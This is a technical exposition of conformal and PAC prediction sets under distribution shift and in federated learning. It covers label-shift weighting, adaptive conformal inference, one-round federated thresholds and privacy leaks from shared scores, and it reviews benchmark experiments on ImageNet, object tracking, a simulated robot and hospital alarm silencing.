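In 2021 Park and colleagues tested these methods on two image collections, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001. DomainNet has 345 classes of objects in six styles, such as sketches and photographs. They trained the network on all six styles, calibrated on 50,000 images from all six, and tested on each style separately. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, they calibrated on 20,000 ordinary photographs and tested on photographs with 13 kinds of artificial corruption, or with small changes designed to fool a network. The network was a ResNet-101 also trained on unlabelled images from the new setting.

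Each cell gives the average error and the average number of classes per set over 100 trials.

| New images (2021 experiment) | Ordinary PAC rule | Weighted conformal, estimated weights | Error level ε/b | Worst-case rejection sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six styles | 9.4%, 10.5 | 9.9%, 9.5 | 9.3%, 10.7 | 7.0%, 17.0 |
| Sketches | 14.2%, 13.1 | 11.6%, 18.6 | 2.0%, 141.7 | 7.8%, 40.3 |
| Paintings | 15.9%, 15.4 | 11.3%, 30.0 | 2.5%, 125.4 | 7.6%, 52.8 |
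| Quick drawings | 6.9%, 5.9 | 9.7%, 3.8 | 2.1%, 23.8 | 6.7%, 6.1 |
| Photographs | 7.9%, 8.7 | 8.7%, 7.2 | 3.2%, 47.8 | 6.8%, 11.8 |
| Clip art | 10.5%, 10.2 | 10.1%, 10.9 | 0%, 345 | 6.0%, 25.7 |
| Infographics | 36.3%, 36.4 | 11.4%, 165.1 | 0%, 345 | 7.8%, 216.4 |
| ImageNet, corrupted | 12.7%, 9.3 | 11.1%, 67.0 | 0%, 1,000 | 6.1%, 35.8 |
| ImageNet, deliberately altered | 9.0%, 5.5 | 9.6%, 4.7 | 0%, 1,000 | 4.9%, 13.9 |

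The first row appears to be a control without a shift. The ordinary PAC rule and weighted conformal prediction both exceeded 10% error on the same five of the other eight rows. With correct weights, the average error of weighted conformal prediction should exceed 10% only by chance, so inaccurate weight estimates probably caused the excess on DomainNet. Rejection sampling with a single estimated weight per bin, instead of an interval, exceeded 10% on sketches, paintings and infographics.

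Only three methods had average errors of at most 10% in all nine rows. Averaged over those rows, worst-case rejection sampling listed 12% of all classes, and the method that lowers the error level to ε/b listed 56%. The third method, rejection sampling with weights taken directly from the second classifier, without the bins, averaged 32% because it listed all 1,000 classes on both ImageNet shifts.

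Valid sets could still be too large to be useful. On infographics, where the network's top answer was wrong 71% of the time, the worst-case method included 216 of 345 classes. On quick drawings, which were easier than the average image, the ordinary rule needed no correction.

The ImageNet results are less closely tied to the proof than the DomainNet results. A corrupted photograph practically never occurs among clean ones, so its weight is infinite if computed from pixels. The researchers instead compared the network's internal representations of the images, after training the network to make those of clean and corrupted images similar. The proof then requires that images with the same representation have the same label probabilities in both collections. This assumption is much harder to justify than the one for DomainNet, where the calibration data already included sketches.

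### When some answers become more common

Label shift occurs when the frequency of each class changes but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. In a pandemic, for example, a disease may become more common without looking any different on an X-ray. Label shift has one importance weight per class, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates) handles it with the same weighted threshold as covariate shift.

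Label shift generally changes the probability of a label given the input, which is assumed to stay the same under covariate shift. If melanoma rises from 10% to 30% of lesions, a photograph that gives no information about the diagnosis goes from a 10% chance of showing melanoma to a 30% chance. A deployer therefore has to know which kind of shift has occurred before choosing a method.

Si, Park and colleagues (2023), in *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift*, estimate the class weights without new labels. They use the confusion matrix, which records how often each combination of predicted and true class occurs. Suppose that in the calibration data 10% of lesions are melanomas, and the network recognises 80% of these but also calls 10% of moles melanoma:

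| | True melanoma | True mole |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted melanoma | 8% | 9% |
| Predicted mole | 2% | 81% |

At a new clinic, the network predicts melanoma for 31% of patients. If the classes look the same as before, the weights must satisfy

0.08 · w(melanoma) + 0.09 · w(mole) = 0.31

0.02 · w(melanoma) + 0.81 · w(mole) = 0.69

The solution is 3 for melanoma and 0.78 for mole, so 30% of the new patients have melanoma. The equations have a single solution only if the matrix is invertible. It is not invertible if, for example, the network predicts both classes equally often whatever the true class is. A deployer can test whether the matrix is invertible.

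All the numbers in these equations are estimates, so Si and colleagues compute a confidence interval for each. They solve the equations by Gaussian elimination, which removes one unknown at a time, and at every step they compute the smallest and largest value each number could have. They then use the resulting weight intervals in worst-case rejection sampling. With ten classes there are 110 confidence intervals, and δ has to be divided among them. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes there would be about a million, so the method suits problems with few classes.

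The researchers tested the method in 2023 on five datasets, with 100 repetitions each. In the chest X-ray test, lung nodules rose from 4.5% to 44.5% of cases. The method kept to the error limit in every experiment. Lowering the error level did too, but it produced larger sets except when the shift was small and data were limited. The ordinary PAC rule, weighted conformal prediction and rejection sampling without intervals did not reliably keep to the limit. The researchers created every shift by resampling, which ensured that each class looked the same before and after the shift. For the X-rays, they set ε to 0.3, which lets the sets miss up to 30% of diagnoses.

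Separate thresholds for each class require no weights. If the sets cover at least 90% of melanomas and 90% of moles, they cover at least 90% of any mixture of the two. Separate day and night thresholds would likewise preserve the car's coverage when the mix of day and night images changes.

### Adjusting the threshold after each answer

Adaptive conformal inference makes no assumption about how the data change. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the error level each time the true answer becomes known:

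ε_{t+1} = ε_t + γ(ε − miss_t)

Here ε_t is the level used for case t, miss_t is 1 if the set left out the correct answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the level by 0.009, which makes the next set larger. A covered answer raises the level by 0.001.

If the level falls below 0, the set lists every answer and cannot miss, so the level rises again. If it goes above 1, the set is empty and must miss, so the level falls. It therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the updates over T cases gives

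share of misses − ε = (ε_1 − ε_{T+1}) / (γT).

With a starting value of 0.1, the right side is at most 0.11/(0.01 × 1,000) = 0.011 after 1,000 cases, so the share of misses is at most 11.1%, even if an opponent chose the data. A larger step size reacts faster but makes the set sizes less stable. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) describes versions in which the step size shrinks over time. These versions keep the long-run coverage, and the threshold settles at the right value if the data do not change.

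The bound applies to the running total, not to any one case. In the example, up to twelve sets in a row could miss the correct answer before the method lists every possible answer. Cheng, Liang and Barber (2026), in *Rolling Conformal Prediction in Sequential Model Training*, note that coverage at a given moment requires further assumptions about the data.

The original paper's result about coverage over short periods assumed a known amount of change, a specific statistical model of the data and a predictor that is never retrained. In *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), Gibbs and Candès call these assumptions unrealistic and give a new bound that doesn't need them. Interpreting it as a bound on coverage still requires the scores to have a smooth distribution.

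The network may also change while the data distribution stays the same, for instance when a company keeps training a language model after release. Cheng and colleagues score each new example with the current network before training on it. At any chosen time, coverage is at least 1 − 2ε (80% for ε = 0.1), however the training proceeds. This result requires exchangeable data, so it does not protect against a shift in the distribution.

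### What a deployer can check

| Method | What it assumes instead of "same distribution" | Whether a deployer can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted conformal prediction, rejection sampling | Same relation of answer to input; known weights | The relation only with new labels; the weights only if the deployer knows how the inputs changed |
| Worst-case rejection sampling | Same relation; weights inside the intervals | The relation only with new labels; the intervals need a smoothness condition that nobody can measure for images |
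| PAC sets under label shift | Each class looks the same; invertible confusion matrix | The looks only with new labels; the matrix yes |
| Separate thresholds | Cases within each group or class stay the same | Only with new labels |
| Adaptive conformal inference | The true answer arrives after each prediction | Yes |

In most of these cases the difficulty is getting new labels, and a deployer who can get them may not need these methods. Twenty-nine newly labelled cases are enough to set a new PAC threshold at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, and a few hundred give much smaller prediction sets. Corrections for shift are most useful when labels are slow or expensive to get but inputs are plentiful. Adaptive conformal inference needs labels continually, so it suits forecasts whose outcomes are soon known, but not a clinic that biopsies only suspicious lesions, because the clinic would never learn about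 most of its misses.

### Inputs that someone alters on purpose

Deliberate changes to the data are the hardest case because the new distribution can depend on the prediction sets. An attacker who finds one ordinary image whose prediction set omits the correct label can submit it repeatedly, unaltered, and coverage on those submissions is zero. If the image was rare in the calibration data, its importance weight is very large, and for a newly made image the weight is infinite.

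The last row of the table of tests is therefore too encouraging. Park and colleagues used projected gradient descent, an attack that searches for small pixel changes that make a network fail. The attack raised the error of an ordinary ResNet-101 to 99.97%. But the network in the test had trained on unlabelled examples of the altered images, which reduced its error to 28%. Park and colleagues aimed the attack at a standard pretrained network and did not adapt it to this defence or to the threshold. Even the ordinary PAC rule, with no correction for the shift, had an error of only 9.0%. The defender in this experiment has samples of a known attack, which is much easier to defend against than an attacker who adapts.

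Another approach, which Park and colleagues attribute to Cauchois and others, builds sets that are valid for every distribution within a fixed distance of the old one. The deployer has to choose that distance, and an attacker has no reason to stay within it. Adaptive conformal inference keeps its long-run average coverage even against an attacker, provided the true answers keep arriving. But the attacker can still choose which cases fall within the permitted 10% of misses, and each miss makes the sets larger for everyone else.

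## Proofs for networks whose data are spread over many clients

All the thresholds so far come from sorting the calibration scores in one place. In federated learning the scores stay in separate hospitals, so nobody has the full list, and the hospitals' patients and cameras differ. The scattered scores are fairly easy to work around, but the differences between hospitals are harder to handle, because the available proofs either give guarantees that hold on average over hospitals or assume something about how the hospitals differ.

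A server can find the pooled threshold without seeing any scores. Every hospital reports how many of its scores are at most 0.5, and the server adds up the counts and repeats the process with a higher or lower number. Ten rounds locate a threshold between 0 and 1 to within 0.001. But every round has to wait for the slowest hospital, and the number of rounds is often the main bottleneck in federated learning. In *Marginal and training-conditional guarantees in one-shot federated conformal prediction*, Humbert, Le Bars and colleagues (2024) therefore study a method that needs only one round.

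### One score from each hospital

Assume for now that the hospitals are alike, so that all calibration examples and new cases are independent draws from one distribution. Any hospital's own threshold would then be valid everywhere, but it would vary as much as any threshold from a small calibration set. The quantile-of-quantiles method combines K hospitals with n examples each:

1. Each hospital sorts its scores and sends the ℓ-th smallest to the server.
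2. The server sorts the K values it receives and takes the j-th smallest as the threshold q.
3. Every hospital lists the answers that score at most q.

The PAC guarantee follows from using the binomial calculation twice. Let q* again be the threshold that misses exactly a share ε of patients. A hospital sends a value below q* if at most n − ℓ of its scores are above q*, which has probability

p = Σ_{i=0}^{n−ℓ} (n choose i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(n−i).

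The server's threshold is below q* exactly when at least j of the K values are. The hospitals' samples are independent, so the number of low values also follows a binomial distribution:

P_cal(error > ε) = Σ_{i=j}^{K} (K choose i) p^i (1 − p)^(K−i).

Ties between scores can only lower this probability. The server needs a pair (ℓ, j) for which it is at most δ.

Suppose nine hospitals have 99 lesions each, and each hospital sends its 90th smallest score, which is the ordinary conformal threshold for ε = 0.1. As before, a single hospital's threshold is too low in 46% of draws.

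| Value the server takes | Chance that the error exceeds 10% |
|---|---|
| 5th smallest | 41% |
| 6th | 19% |
| 7th | 6.0% |
| 8th | 1.1% |
| 9th (the largest) | 0.1% |

With δ = 0.05, the 7th value narrowly fails, so the server must take the 8th. Coverage then averages just under 93%. If the hospitals could pool their 891 lesions, the PAC rule would allow 74 misses, and coverage would average 91.6%.

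Much of this difference comes from the coarse steps in j, and a different pair can reduce it. If each hospital sends its 91st score and the server takes the 6th smallest, the error exceeds 10% in 4.2% of draws and coverage averages about 92.0%. Humbert and colleagues give an algorithm that searches all pairs. Among those that meet the guarantee, it picks the one with the lowest 1 − δ quantile of coverage, to avoid needlessly large sets. The search uses only K, n, ε and δ, so the server can run it before any hospital computes a score.

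An average guarantee is cheaper. With ℓ = 90, the 5th smallest value is enough, since coverage then averages about 90.2% over calibration sets.

When hospitals have different numbers of examples, Humbert and colleagues let hospital k send its own conformal threshold, the score with rank ⌈(1 − ε)(n_k + 1)⌉. This threshold is too low with probability p_k, which can differ between hospitals. The number of low thresholds follows a Poisson-binomial distribution, like the number of heads from coins with different biases, and the server again picks j to keep the failure probability below δ.

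With few hospitals, even the largest possible j may be too low. If three hospitals take part, each with 99 lesions, all three conformal thresholds are too low in 10% of draws, so even using the largest threshold doesn't meet δ = 0.05. The hospitals can fix this by sending higher-ranked scores. If each sends its 91st score instead of its 90th, the largest of the three is too low in only 3.7% of draws.

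Lu and Kalpathy-Cramer's earlier method, which averages the hospitals' thresholds, has no coverage proof. One small hospital can also make the average infinite, because at ε = 0.1 a hospital with fewer than nine examples has an infinite threshold. The quantile-of-quantiles method counts an infinite threshold as just one of the high values.

### The loss against pooled data

A finite PAC threshold exists whenever the total number of examples N is at least ln δ / ln(1 − ε), whether the data are pooled or split across clients. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the minimum is 29 examples, even if 29 clients hold one each.

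Humbert and colleagues also bound how far coverage can exceed the target. For large enough K and n, and without ties, it is at most

1 − ε + 12 · max( 2√(ln(1/δ)), 1 ) / √( (K + 2)(n + 2) )

with probability at least 1 − δ. The excess shrinks like 1/√N, as it does for pooled data, and on that basis they describe the loss from using one round as insignificant. The constant is far too large for the bound to be useful at realistic sizes, however. For the nine hospitals and δ = 0.05, the second term is more than 100 percentage points, and it falls to one point only with about 17 million examples.

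Their numerical results are better evidence. If no two scores are equal, the distribution of coverage depends only on K, n, ℓ and j, so they could compute it exactly, without any data, for sizes from 2 to 1,000. By a fitted formula for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.2, average coverage exceeds the target by about 0.341/√N for the one-round method and 0.257/√N for pooled data. For 891 lesions, these are about 1.1 and 0.9 percentage points, respectively.

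All of this depends on the hospitals having similar data. If one of the nine has lesions that are much harder for the network, its value will be the largest, and a server that takes the 8th smallest value will never use it.

### A guarantee averaged over unlike hospitals

*Federated Conformal Predictors for Distributed Uncertainty Quantification* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) replaces exchangeability with partial exchangeability. If the clients are hospitals, this means that each hospital's calibration scores and the score of a new patient there are equally likely to come in any order, whatever the scores at the other hospitals. Partial exchangeability does not require the hospitals' distributions to be related.

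The new patient comes from hospital k with probability

λ_k = (n_k + 1) / (N + K).

Larger hospitals therefore count for more, roughly in proportion to their calibration data. The threshold q is the score with rank

r = ⌈(1 − ε)(N + K)⌉

among all N calibration scores. (The theorem in the paper calls this the r-th "largest" score, but its proof counts from the smallest.) Coverage is then at least 1 − ε, and at most 1 − ε + K/(N + K) if no two scores are equal.

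The ordinary rank argument adds one unseen score to the list. Here every hospital needs one of its own, which explains the K in the formula:

1. Imagine that each hospital has one more patient, so that there are N + K scores in all. Let q′ be the r-th smallest of them.
2. Suppose that M_k of the n_k + 1 scores at hospital k are at most q′. The new patient there is equally likely to have any of the hospital's scores, so the chance of a score of at most q′ is M_k/(n_k + 1).
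3. Multiply by λ_k and add up over the hospitals. The factors n_k + 1 cancel, which leaves the sum of the M_k divided by N + K. This is at least r/(N + K), and so at least 1 − ε.
4. The real threshold q is the r-th smallest of only N scores. Removing scores from a list can only raise its r-th smallest value, so q is at least q′, and coverage is at least 1 − ε.

The paper's proof omits the imaginary list and treats the number of calibration scores below q as fixed, although that number depends on which score belongs to the new patient. Ranking all N + K scores first closes this gap.

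For nine hospitals with 99 lesions each, r is 810, whereas pooled data from a single distribution would need only the 803rd of the 891 scores. Coverage is between 90% and 91%. The hospitals can send summaries instead of every score, and the server can estimate the threshold from these. If the estimate's rank is off by half a percent of N, coverage falls by at most about half a percentage point.

The extra K can make prediction sets too large to be useful when clients have little data. With 25 clients and 4 examples each, N + K is 125 and r is 113, but there are only 100 scores. The threshold is therefore infinite, and the theorem guarantees 90% coverage only for a set that contains every possible answer. The lowest error level with a finite threshold is K/(N + K), here 20%. For ε = 0.1, clients need at least nine examples each on average.

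This limit comes from the rank formula, which allows for all 25 unseen scores being high at once, but the largest of the 100 scores would miss at most 1% of new patients on average. If the hospitals are sorted from highest to lowest by their top score, counting the new patient's, then the new patient at the first hospital exceeds all 100 scores only by having the top score there, which has a chance of 1/5. The new patient at the second hospital exceeds them only if the new patients at both hospitals have the top scores at their own hospitals, which has a chance of 1/25, and so on. These chances add up to at most 1/4, and dividing by the 25 hospitals gives an average of at most 1%.

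### What an average over hospitals can hide

Ten hospitals of equal size can average 90% coverage with nine at 100% and one at 0%. The threshold of Lu and colleagues comes close to this if every lesion at one hospital scores higher than every lesion at the other nine. With 99 lesions per hospital, r is 900, so the threshold is the 900th smallest of the 990 scores. The nine easier hospitals supply the 891 lowest, which makes the threshold the 9th smallest score at the tenth hospital, where coverage averages 9%. Increasing the number of lesions per hospital to 9,999 makes the threshold more accurate for the mixture of hospitals, but average coverage at the tenth falls to 0.09%.

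The guarantee on average coverage also fails if patients arrive in different proportions from those assumed. In the example with 99 lesions per hospital, overall coverage would drop to about 55% if half of all new patients came from the tenth hospital.

Lu and colleagues cover some of these cases with a more cautious threshold. If each hospital's true share is at least 95% of the assumed λ_k, dividing r by 0.95 before rounding is enough. For nine hospitals with 99 lesions each, this raises the rank from 810 to 853. If every hospital should count equally regardless of its size, q has to satisfy

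(1/K) Σ_k m_k(q) / (n_k + 1) ≥ 1 − ε,

where m_k(q) is the number of scores at hospital k that are at most q. And if the mixture could be anything, the same approach requires this ratio to be at least 1 − ε at every hospital. The threshold is then the highest of the hospitals' own conformal thresholds. This protects the tenth hospital, but the other nine get unnecessarily large sets.

### Guarantees for one hospital

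The simplest way to get a guarantee for each hospital is for all of them to share the network and for each to set its own threshold using only its own calibration lesions. The ordinary proofs then apply at each hospital, given at least 9 examples for the average guarantee or 29 for the PAC guarantee, and no hospital has to share its scores. More elaborate methods can improve on this baseline mainly where a hospital has little data. With 25 lesions, for example, coverage has a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points between calibration sets.

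Plassier, Makni and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction for Federated Uncertainty Quantification Under Label Shift*, use scores from other hospitals and weight them by diagnosis. They assume label shift between hospitals, so scores for a diagnosis three times as common at the target hospital as overall get a weight of 3.

Calculating the exact weights would require summing over all orderings of the N examples, because each example comes from its own hospital's distribution. The method avoids this by using a random subset of about half the examples. It randomly chooses how many to take from each hospital, so that the subset resembles independent draws from the overall mixture.

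The theorem for known class frequencies bounds the distance between coverage and 1 − ε in both directions. If every hospital has at least 12 ln N examples, the distance is at most

6/N + (36 + 6 ln N) · w_max² / N,

where w_max is the largest weight. For w_max = 3, the bound is about 70 percentage points with 1,000 examples, 8 with 10,000, and 1 with 100,000. The true error may be much smaller, but for a small group of hospitals the theorem proves almost nothing. Hospitals with fewer examples add a further term, so including them can weaken the guarantee.

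Estimating the class frequencies adds another error. The bound on this error includes a term equal to 6 divided by the square root of the number of training labels at the target hospital, which is 20 percentage points for 900 labels. The paper therefore recommends estimating frequencies for groups of similar hospitals, which makes the guarantee less specific to each hospital.

If the hospitals' images differ instead, for example because of their cameras, this is called covariate shift. In *Efficient Conformal Prediction under Data Heterogeneity*, Plassier, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2023) weight each score by how much more likely its image is at the target hospital than in the combined data. If these weights are known and extreme values are rare enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the target hospital's error differs from ε by at most a margin that shrinks like 1/√N.

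In a small 2023 simulation, borrowing 80 calibration examples from another source to add to the target's 20 made coverage more stable, reducing its standard deviation from 6.6 percentage points to 4.9. With real images the weights are unknown, so the researchers estimate them by treating the network's internal features for each class as normally distributed. Their theorem doesn't cover errors in this estimate.

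*Multi-Agent Conformal Prediction with Personalized Statistical Validity* (Vejling, Mazoyer and colleagues, 2026) combines such weights with the quantile-of-quantiles method. Each hospital weights its scores by how typical the images are of the target hospital, then sends the server a weighted quantile. The server takes a weighted quantile of these, giving more weight to hospitals similar to the target.

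The method replaces n_k in the Beta distribution of coverage with the effective number of examples, (Σw)²/Σw². A hospital with 99 lesions might count as having only 40. The server simulates coverage many times from these Beta distributions and chooses quantiles that meet the average or the PAC target. The theorem holds only in the limit as every hospital's calibration set grows, so it gives no error bound for any fixed number of lesions. In a one-round version, each hospital sends its quantile and two totals in advance, instead of a new quantile for every patient.

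### Guarantees for groups that span hospitals

Any one hospital may have too few patients over 60, or with dark skin, to set a separate threshold for them. *Efficient Federated Conformal Prediction with Group-Conditional Guarantee* (Wen, Simeone and Xing, 2026) extends the regression method of Gibbs and colleagues to this case, under the name GC-FCP. The groups may overlap, but the developers must name them in advance and know the share π_k of future patients who will come from each hospital.

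The quantile regression that sets the threshold gives each example from hospital k the weight π_k/(n_k + 1). It includes the new patient's score once for every hospital, because nobody knows which hospital's distribution the new patient comes from. If the server holds all the scores and group memberships, coverage is at least 1 − ε in every named group, for any number of examples.

The extra copies of the new score have the same drawback as the K in Lu and colleagues' rank, but now within each group. With ten hospitals of equal size and weight and groups that don't overlap, a group needs about 90 calibration lesions in total before its threshold is finite at ε = 0.1, compared with 9 if the hospitals were alike. The guarantee also holds only on average over the hospitals that a group's members come from, so coverage could still be low for older patients at one hospital.

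To avoid sending every score, each hospital sorts its examples by their exact combination of groups and sends a compressed summary for each combination. Three overlapping groups give up to seven combinations, and ten give up to 1,023. Wen and colleagues also derive coverage bounds for this version, which depend on how much the summaries are compressed. The guarantee does not cover private groups that only one hospital can identify.

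The methods differ in how much they prove for a fixed number of examples:

| Method | What it assumes about the clients | Whose coverage | Proof for a finite sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile-of-quantiles | All have the same distribution | Any new case | Yes, average or PAC |
| Partial exchangeability | Known share of new cases from each | Average over clients | Yes, average over calibration sets |
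| Own threshold at each client | Nothing in common | Each client | Yes, average or PAC |
| Label-shift weights | Each class looks the same; known frequencies | One client | Only within a margin, often a wide one |
| Covariate-shift weights | Same relation of answer to input; known weights | One client | Only within a margin, with probability 1 − δ |
| Weighted quantile-of-quantiles | Same relation; estimated weights | One client | No, only in the limit |
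| GC-FCP, all scores at the server | Known shares; groups named in advance | Each group, averaged over clients | Yes, average over calibration sets |

All of these results assume that clients report honestly. Clients that send false values need separate defences.

### What shared scores and thresholds can reveal

In all of these methods, the photographs stay at the hospitals, but the numbers the hospitals send still depend on individual patients. Lu and colleagues warn that sharing all the scores could compromise privacy, though they don't demonstrate an attack.

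An attacker who has the network, a photograph of a particular patient, and a hospital's list of scores could infer the patient's diagnosis. The attacker computes the patient's score for each possible diagnosis, say 0.0513 for mole, 0.9587 for melanoma and 0.9900 for keratosis, and searches the list for these numbers. If the list contains 0.9587, the patient was probably in the calibration set and probably has melanoma.

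A single threshold per hospital reveals much less, but it is still one patient's exact score. Rounding it up, for example from 0.9587 to 0.96, makes a match with a patient's score far less informative. This can't reduce coverage, because a higher threshold can only add answers to the prediction sets. A threshold also shows roughly how well the network performs at a hospital, which the hospital may prefer to keep private.

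Summaries can expose individuals as well. Lu and colleagues and Wen and colleagues both use T-Digest, an algorithm that sorts scores into clusters and keeps the average and size of each cluster. The clusters are smallest near the extremes, where one may contain a single score. GC-FCP needs a separate summary for each combination of groups, and some combinations may have only one patient. In the covariate-shift method of Plassier and colleagues, hospitals share the average features of the images in each class. If a hospital has only one melanoma image, the average for that class is the feature vector of that patient's image.

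Differential privacy gives a formal limit on such leaks. It requires that changing one person's record hardly changes the probability of any output, which usually means adding random noise. In the label-shift method of Plassier and colleagues, the hospitals compute the threshold together over several rounds by minimising the asymmetric loss used for quantile regression. Each hospital adds noise to its updates and to the class counts it sends. The privacy theorem limits what a third party can learn from the threshold calculation. But the full procedure also has the hospitals send their scores, which the noise in the updates doesn't hide from the server.

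Lu and colleagues sketch another approach, in which the server picks the threshold's rank at random, with ranks near the target most likely. With 891 scores and a privacy parameter of 1, the chosen rank has a standard deviation of about 2.8, or 0.3 percentage points of coverage. Their corollary gives a much more conservative guarantee of slightly less than 1 − 2ε coverage, or just under 80% for ε = 0.1.

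The sketch also fails to satisfy the definition of differential privacy, however much noise goes into the rank, because it outputs one of the actual scores. A score that only one patient has could not appear if that patient's record were different. Choosing the threshold from a fixed grid of values, such as 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, would avoid the problem.

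## Benchmark experiments on networks trained at one site and at many

If the calibration and test images are random halves of one collection, 90% coverage follows from the rank argument, so measuring it only checks the code. For example, sorting the scores in the wrong direction gives 10% coverage, which is easy to notice. Benchmarks are more informative about the size of the sets, which no theorem predicts, and about what happens when the rank argument's conditions fail.

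A single run is weak evidence, even that the code is correct. In 2020 Park and colleagues tried the PAC rule on two small regression datasets, with ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and calibration sets of 70 and 100 examples. At these sizes the rule allows 2 and 4 calibration misses, so the error should average 4% to 5%. The measured error was 6.0% on one dataset and 12.5% on the other. Park and colleagues attribute the 12.5% to the fairly large δ, but a small test set, related examples or a programming mistake could also explain it. Repeating the experiment on a hundred random splits would narrow down the cause.

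### Photographs, video and a simulated robot

The main test in the same paper used ImageNet, with n = 20,000, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.00001. The best network, a ResNet, gave a wrong top answer for 21.3% of test images, while the prediction sets had to miss the correct label for less than 1%. At these values the PAC rule allows about 140 misses of the 20,000, so the sets' error rate should be near 0.7%. It was 0.66% for AlexNet and 0.61% for GoogLeNet, two older networks.

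Park and colleagues show set sizes only in plots, so comparisons are more useful than individual values. Sets were much larger for images that the ResNet misclassified. They were also larger for networks with higher classification error. AlexNet (47.8% error) had the largest sets, followed by GoogLeNet (29.4%) and the ResNet. Lowering ε enlarged the sets far more than lowering δ, as expected from the formulas.

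Temperature scaling noticeably reduced the largest sets for the ResNet and also helped AlexNet, but it made the sets for GoogLeNet larger. Park and colleagues conclude that engineers may need to try a network with and without temperature scaling. The comparison needs data outside the calibration set.

The experiment also included sets without a calibrated threshold, which list answers until their probabilities add up to 99%. This rule exceeded the 1% error limit on ImageNet both with and without temperature scaling. The scaled version came close to the limit, but it had a higher error rate and much larger sets than the PAC rule.

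The VC bound gave no usable threshold on ImageNet at these values of ε and δ, or in the two tests below. With looser values it produced valid sets on ImageNet, but they were substantially larger than those from the binomial rule.

The second test was object tracking. A network receives two consecutive video frames and a box around an object in the first, and predicts the four coordinates of the box in the second. For each coordinate it outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The score is minus the logarithm of the predicted density at the true answer, so for a single number the prediction set is

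|y − μ(x)| ≤ σ(x) · √( 2( q − ln( σ(x)√(2π) ) ) ).

With this score, the interval can shrink or even become empty when the network is very unsure. With q = 2, the interval is μ ± 1.5 for σ = 1, μ ± 1.8 for σ = 2, and only μ ± 0.5 for σ = 2.9. For σ = 3 it is empty, because such a wide bell curve is below the cutoff everywhere. Total coverage is unaffected, but the misses fall on the hardest inputs, as in Lei and Wasserman's disc example. A small ε makes q large, so the problem affects only inputs with extremely large σ.

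Independence is a more serious problem for the tracking test. Park and colleagues randomly divided 99 videos into three parts of similar size, so the thousands of frame pairs in the calibration set (the paper gives both 5,000 and 22,761) came from only about 33 videos. Neighbouring frames in a video are nearly identical. The PAC rule needs at least 1,146 independent examples for these values of ε and δ, so the test cannot support a 1% error limit for new videos.

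The third test concerned the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot. A network predicts the robot's next state, again as a mean and a variance, and the set has to contain the whole path over the next 20 steps. The network feeds each predicted mean back in as the next input. Its stated variance covers one step only, so Park and colleagues add the variances up:

variance at step t = σ²(x̄_0) + σ²(x̄_1) + … + σ²(x̄_{t−1}),

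where x̄_i is the predicted state after i steps. If every step has a standard deviation of 0.2, the total after 20 steps is 0.2 × √20, or about 0.9. The sum is a rough approximation because it ignores how the robot's motion magnifies early errors. Calibration on 5,000 simulated runs corrects the overall scale, so a poor approximation makes the sets larger without making them invalid. Temperature scaling, with a separate temperature for each step, reduced the sets a great deal, and adding up the variances reduced them somewhat further.

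Here the runs can be independent, since a simulator can produce any number of them, but they all followed one fixed control policy. If training changes the policy, the robot visits different states and the guarantee no longer holds for the old threshold. Park and colleagues leave this case to future work.

### Silencing hospital alarms

The same paper has a smaller experiment that is closer to a clinical decision. Monitors in a children's hospital sound an alarm when blood oxygen drops, and most of the alarms are false. The network sorts alarms into true and false, and the proposed rule silences an alarm if its prediction set is {false}. With n = 1,000, ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.00001, the test gave these results:

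| | Silenced | Not silenced | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 176 | 454 | 630 |
| True alarms | 13 | 174 | 187 |

The sets missed the right answer for 13 of the 817 alarms, or 1.59%, which is within the limit of 2%. All 13 were true alarms that the rule would have silenced, and they made up 7% of the real emergencies. The guarantee limits the share of misses among all alarms, so it does not support Park and colleagues' inference that a silenced alarm is false with a probability of at least 98%. In this test, 13 of the 189 silenced alarms were true, so only 93.1% were false.

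The measured error was also four times what it should have been. For 1,000 independent examples, the PAC rule allows only 3 misses, so the error should average 0.4%. Chance alone would produce a gap this large well under 1% of the time. A plausible cause is that the alarms were not independent, because they all came from only 100 children. The result met the experiment's criterion because the measured error stayed below ε. Comparing the error with the expected 0.4% is a stricter test and gives an early sign that an assumption has failed.

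### What happens when each client has different classes

The experiments on federated learning measure how much larger the prediction sets become when no single site has all the training data. In 2023, Lu and colleagues divided public image collections among simulated clients by class. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, and each of five clients received two, so one client might have only cats and dogs. The researchers then trained the same kind of network in several ways and set the thresholds from the combined calibration scores of all clients.

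Federated averaging works poorly when each client has only some of the classes. A client that has only images of cats and dogs can lower its training loss by assigning no probability to ships. The other clients' networks similarly learn to exclude classes missing from their own data, so the server averages networks whose predictions conflict.

Train-Convexify-Train (TCT), which Yaodong Yu and colleagues proposed in 2022, has two stages:

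1. The clients train a network by federated averaging for half of the usual rounds. Call its weights w₀.
2. The clients replace the network by its linear approximation around w₀,

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀) · (w − w₀),

and train w together for the remaining rounds.

The gradients ∇f(x; w₀) stay fixed during the second stage, so the output is a weighted sum of fixed features. The training loss is then convex and has no separate local minima where different clients could end up, which makes it much easier for clients with different data to reach a common solution. The first stage still has to learn useful features.

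The table gives the average number of answers per set at a target of 90%. Measured coverage was 90% or 91% in every case.

| Images (2023 experiment) | Central training | TCT | Federated averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 classes | 1.1 | 1.3 | 3.8 |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | 4.8 | 5.6 | 17.3 |
| Colon tissue, 9 classes | 1.0 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| Kidney tissue, 8 classes | 3.0 | 2.7 | 5.3 |
| Skin lesions, 7 classes | 1.7 | 2.4 | 3.1 |
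| 114 skin conditions, clients split by type of disease | 16.1 | 20.0 | 24.9 |
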